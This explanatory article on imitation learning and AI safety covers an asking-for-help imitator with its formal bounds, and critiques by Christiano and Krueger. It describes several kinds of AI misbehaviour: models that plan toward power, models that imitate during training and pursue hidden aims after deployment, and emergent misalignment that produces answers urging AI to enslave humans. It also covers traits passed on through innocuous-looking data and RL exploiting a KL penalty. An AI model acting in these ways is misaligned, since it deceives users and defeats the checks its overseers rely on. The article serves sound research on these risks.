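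$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\,\text{kept}}\pi(a),\qquad p_{\text{ask}}=1-\sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose a helper in the workshop has three candidate models of an experienced assistant.

| Model | Weight | Fetch hammer | Fetch screwdriver | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If α is 0.05, the learner drops model C. It fetches the hammer with probability 0.5, fetches the screwdriver or waits with probability 0.1 each, and asks with probability 0.3. If α is 0.01, it keeps C, which predicts that the expert would never fetch the hammer here. The learner then won't fetch the hammer without asking, and it asks with probability 0.8. A smaller α makes the learner safer but more annoying to use, because it asks more often.

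Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had 3¹², or about half a million, candidate models. A client quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes, for example if someone who always wanted a Michelin star didn't get one. Over 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients needed a restaurant in about three eighths of the steps, so the expert handled only about 4% of requests. This is encouraging, but the true expert was among the candidate models and the clients' tastes never changed.

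### How unlikely events stay unlikely

The guarantee starts from a simple observation. As long as the true model of the expert is among those the learner keeps, the minimum can't exceed the expert's own probability for any action. The learner can also take that action by asking, in which case the expert chooses it with the usual probability. Adding the two gives

$$P_{\text{learner}}(a)\le(1+p_{\text{ask}})\,P_{\text{expert}}(a)$$

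If the learner asks the expert for help with probability 0.3 at each of ten steps and never at any other step, no sequence of events can be more than 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as likely as it would be with the expert acting. An event the expert would never cause still has zero probability.

Two other theorems make this useful. With w for the true model's initial weight, the learner keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The learner also asks less and less, because the expected sum of $p_{\text{ask}}^3$ over all time is at most

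$$s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. The main theorem combines these results. If the expert would cause some bad event within t steps with probability p, the probability that the learner causes it while keeping the true model is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{(t^2s)^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. It falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when p is less than about $e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. With 25 steps, five actions, an α of 0.01 and a learner that already gives the true model a weight of 0.5, the bad event has to be rarer than 1 in 10²⁴⁸⁶ under the expert. For a task this short, the simple observation gives a far better bound, because $p_{\text{ask}}$ is never above 1 and the probability can at most double at each step. An event with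 a chance of 1 in 10 billion under the expert would have a chance of at most 0.34% under the learner, plus up to 2% for the possibility that the true model drops out. The theorem therefore shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but its bound is too loose to certify any practical system.

The assumptions are demanding too. The true expert must be on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w for a real expert. The environment must also respond the same way whether the learner or the expert acts. Partners in the earlier experiments often broke this condition. For example, the Overcooked players learned to stay out of the way of an agent that didn't yield.

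The method is computable if the list contains every program that runs within a set time limit, with shorter programs given more weight. But in a later paper, two of the same researchers and their co-authors describe the method as intractable without approximations.

### Stacking blocks slowly

Christiano's main objection is that real copies are inexact. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over in the same way the person does.

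If the robot knocks the blocks over in a fraction f of its attempts, the probability that a random attempt by the robot matches a random attempt by the person is 0.05f. This is highest when f is 1, so the best imitator by this measure is a robot that always fails. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Exact imitation is impossible here, and "never do anything I wouldn't do" is the wrong aim. Christiano thinks the sensible response is to go back to maximising a reward, such as a rater's score for how well an action achieves what the person intended.

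The problem is worse for continuous actions, where the lower bound from Simchowitz and colleagues shows that a small error on the expert's states can grow exponentially once the copy acts. Even when errors don't grow, the rare ones may matter most. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations guaranteed that the copy departed from the expert in at most about 1.8% of episodes. The same formula requires about 18 million demonstrations to guarantee at most one in a million. An assistant that handles ten million requests a day could still depart from the expert in ten of them, and the training loss wouldn't show whether those departures were harmless.

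### The expert's ability as a ceiling

An AI that imitates one person can't be expected to do what that person can't. Christiano points out that robots already perform movements that would be very hard for a person operating them by remote control. He suggests imitating a person who has help from another AI system. One system learns basic movements, the person uses it to perform a longer task, and a second system learns to imitate the person and the first system working together.

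Recording people who work with a powerful AI assistant raises the limit on what the copy can do, but it weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument. They rely on what humans have never done, and a person with such an assistant can do things no human has done. The safety of the copy then depends partly on the safety of the assistant that helped make the recordings.

### Copying a planner

David Krueger raised a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, so a model that predicts their decisions well has probably learned something like planning. But its planning may differ from a person's, for example by having no limit on how far ahead it looks or how much of something it aims to get. The model could then pursue goals nobody intended, and might seek power because power is useful for most goals.

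Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small errors in copying a person may be harmless, and that engineers might be able to restrict a model so that it can't learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner without limits would be easy to tell from a person. Even people who try very hard, such as engineers making ever smaller chips, don't first secure control of the world, so a model that predicted unlimited planning would fit recordings of people badly. A model could fit them better by predicting ordinary human behaviour in most situations and unlimited planning in a few, but that is a more complicated explanation of the data, and learning algorithms tend to favour simple ones.

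The reply is convincing for a model trained on a wide range of human behaviour. It is weaker for a helper trained on one narrow job, where short-term and long-term planning might lead to the same recorded actions. Similarly, "go right twice" and "walk to the switch" both fitted every demonstration in the door grid. However, a narrow helper is less likely to be capable of anything catastrophic, so the cases where the data are most ambiguous are probably not the most dangerous.

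Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that contains an agent with its own aims, which imitates people during training and waits until deployment to pursue those aims. They adapt this argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples involve RL. Such a model would need one part that predicts what a person would do and another that decides whether to follow the prediction. During training, the second part would always have to say "yes", so a constant "yes" could replace it. Cohen and Hutter expect training to remove the second part, because its parameters would be more useful for predicting people. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

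Their answer to one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments is simpler. A model that can predict a person's planning must be able to plan, but it can work out a plan without carrying it out. To predict how a burglar will break into a house, for example, a model has to work out a route, but its output is still only a prediction. This reply is weaker once engineers turn predictions into actions, as they do with every imitator in use. The imitator's behavior then depends on whose actions it has learned to predict.

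### Six thousand insecure programs

Experiments show that even a narrow set of examples can change the kind of person a language model imitates. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to coding were also misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. For GPT-4.1, the share of misaligned answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

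In their controls, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, and so comes to imitate the sort of assistant that would secretly give a user flawed code.

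*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on four model families, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and scored 30 answers to each of the eight questions. Alignment fell in all four. But the effect varies across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

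More good examples help, but don't fully remove the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a GPT-4o model already trained on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt also contained coding instructions like those in the insecure-code data, substantial misalignment remained on two of the eight questions, and a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed it.

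These experiments undermine the assumption that an imitating model's faults will resemble the faults in its demonstrations. If an expert cuts one kind of corner without telling the user, a model trained on the expert's answers may learn faults well beyond that habit. The experiments don't show that copying a helpful expert makes a model harmful, and the secure-code controls are evidence against this. Every answer in the main dataset was flawed, so the 20% figure is also weak evidence about a dataset with a few bad answers among thousands of good ones.

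### Traits passed on in numbers

A flaw can also pass from teacher to student when the examples seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything in the wrong format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no similar effect.

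They then used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Even after they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the student learned from the teacher's reasoning on school mathematics problems. Although they kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% in the controls.

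The effect almost always required the teacher and student to start from the same model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this, and for squared error the idea takes only a line of algebra. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the unrelated prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. A student that starts from the same place and copies those outputs takes a first step in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

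$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The student never moves against the teacher's change and nearly always moves at least partly along it, whatever the prompts are about. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after full training.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also found a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which is harder to attribute to LoRA.

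A human expert doesn't share a starting point with a language model, so these results give no reason to expect hidden traits in human demonstrations. The risk arises when another model supplies the answers, as in much of today's fine-tuning. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the best teacher for a model was a version of itself trained with RL. This is also the kind of teacher most likely to pass on hidden traits, and the mathematics result suggests that checking its answers one by one may not catch them.

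### Adding a reward to an imitator

RL after imitation can make a model better than the expert it imitated, as it did for the small household agent. But the model is then no longer a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't directly cover it.

Engineers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. With $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ for the imitator and R for the reward, RL then maximises

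$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{copy}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{copy}})$ over the actions the new policy takes, so taking an action that the imitator was very unlikely to take incurs a large penalty. β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{copy}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$. Suppose the imitator nearly always takes an ordinary action with a reward of 1, and takes a rare action with a reward of 5 0.1% of the time.

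| β | Probability of the rare action after RL |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 74.9% |

The engineer wants a small β if the rare action is a better way of helping, but a large one if it scores 5 only because of a fault in the reward. The calculation is identical in both cases, so no value of β both keeps the improvements and blocks the exploits.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem, which is that the penalty measures a policy's distance from the imitator, while safety depends on its distance from the expert. Suppose the expert never takes some harmful action, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives the action a probability of 1%. A policy that takes the action half the time has a divergence of only 1.6 from the imitator, even though its divergence from the expert is infinite.

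More demonstrations don't necessarily fix this. A careful Bayesian imitator must assign some probability to the expert acting normally until something unprecedented happens, then doing whatever gets the most reward. If describing this exception takes 100 extra bits of code, the imitator still gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight it gives to normal behaviour. A policy that follows the exception therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 100 bits, which a limit of 0.1 bits per token would permit after 1,000 tokens. Further data can rule out exceptions triggered by events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

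The proof concerns an idealised imitator, and the researchers say that 2024 systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way. But they found that Mixtral, a large language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that RL exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

As a remedy, they propose using the imitator that asks for help as the starting point. This imitator gives zero probability to any action that one of its kept models rules out, unless the expert chooses that action when asked. RL with this penalty can't raise a probability of zero. They couldn't test the proposal because an imitator that asks for help needs approximations that don't yet exist. The proposal would also limit what RL can add. A helper trained this way could beat the expert by always choosing the best action the expert might take, but it couldn't adopt a better method that the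 expert would never use.
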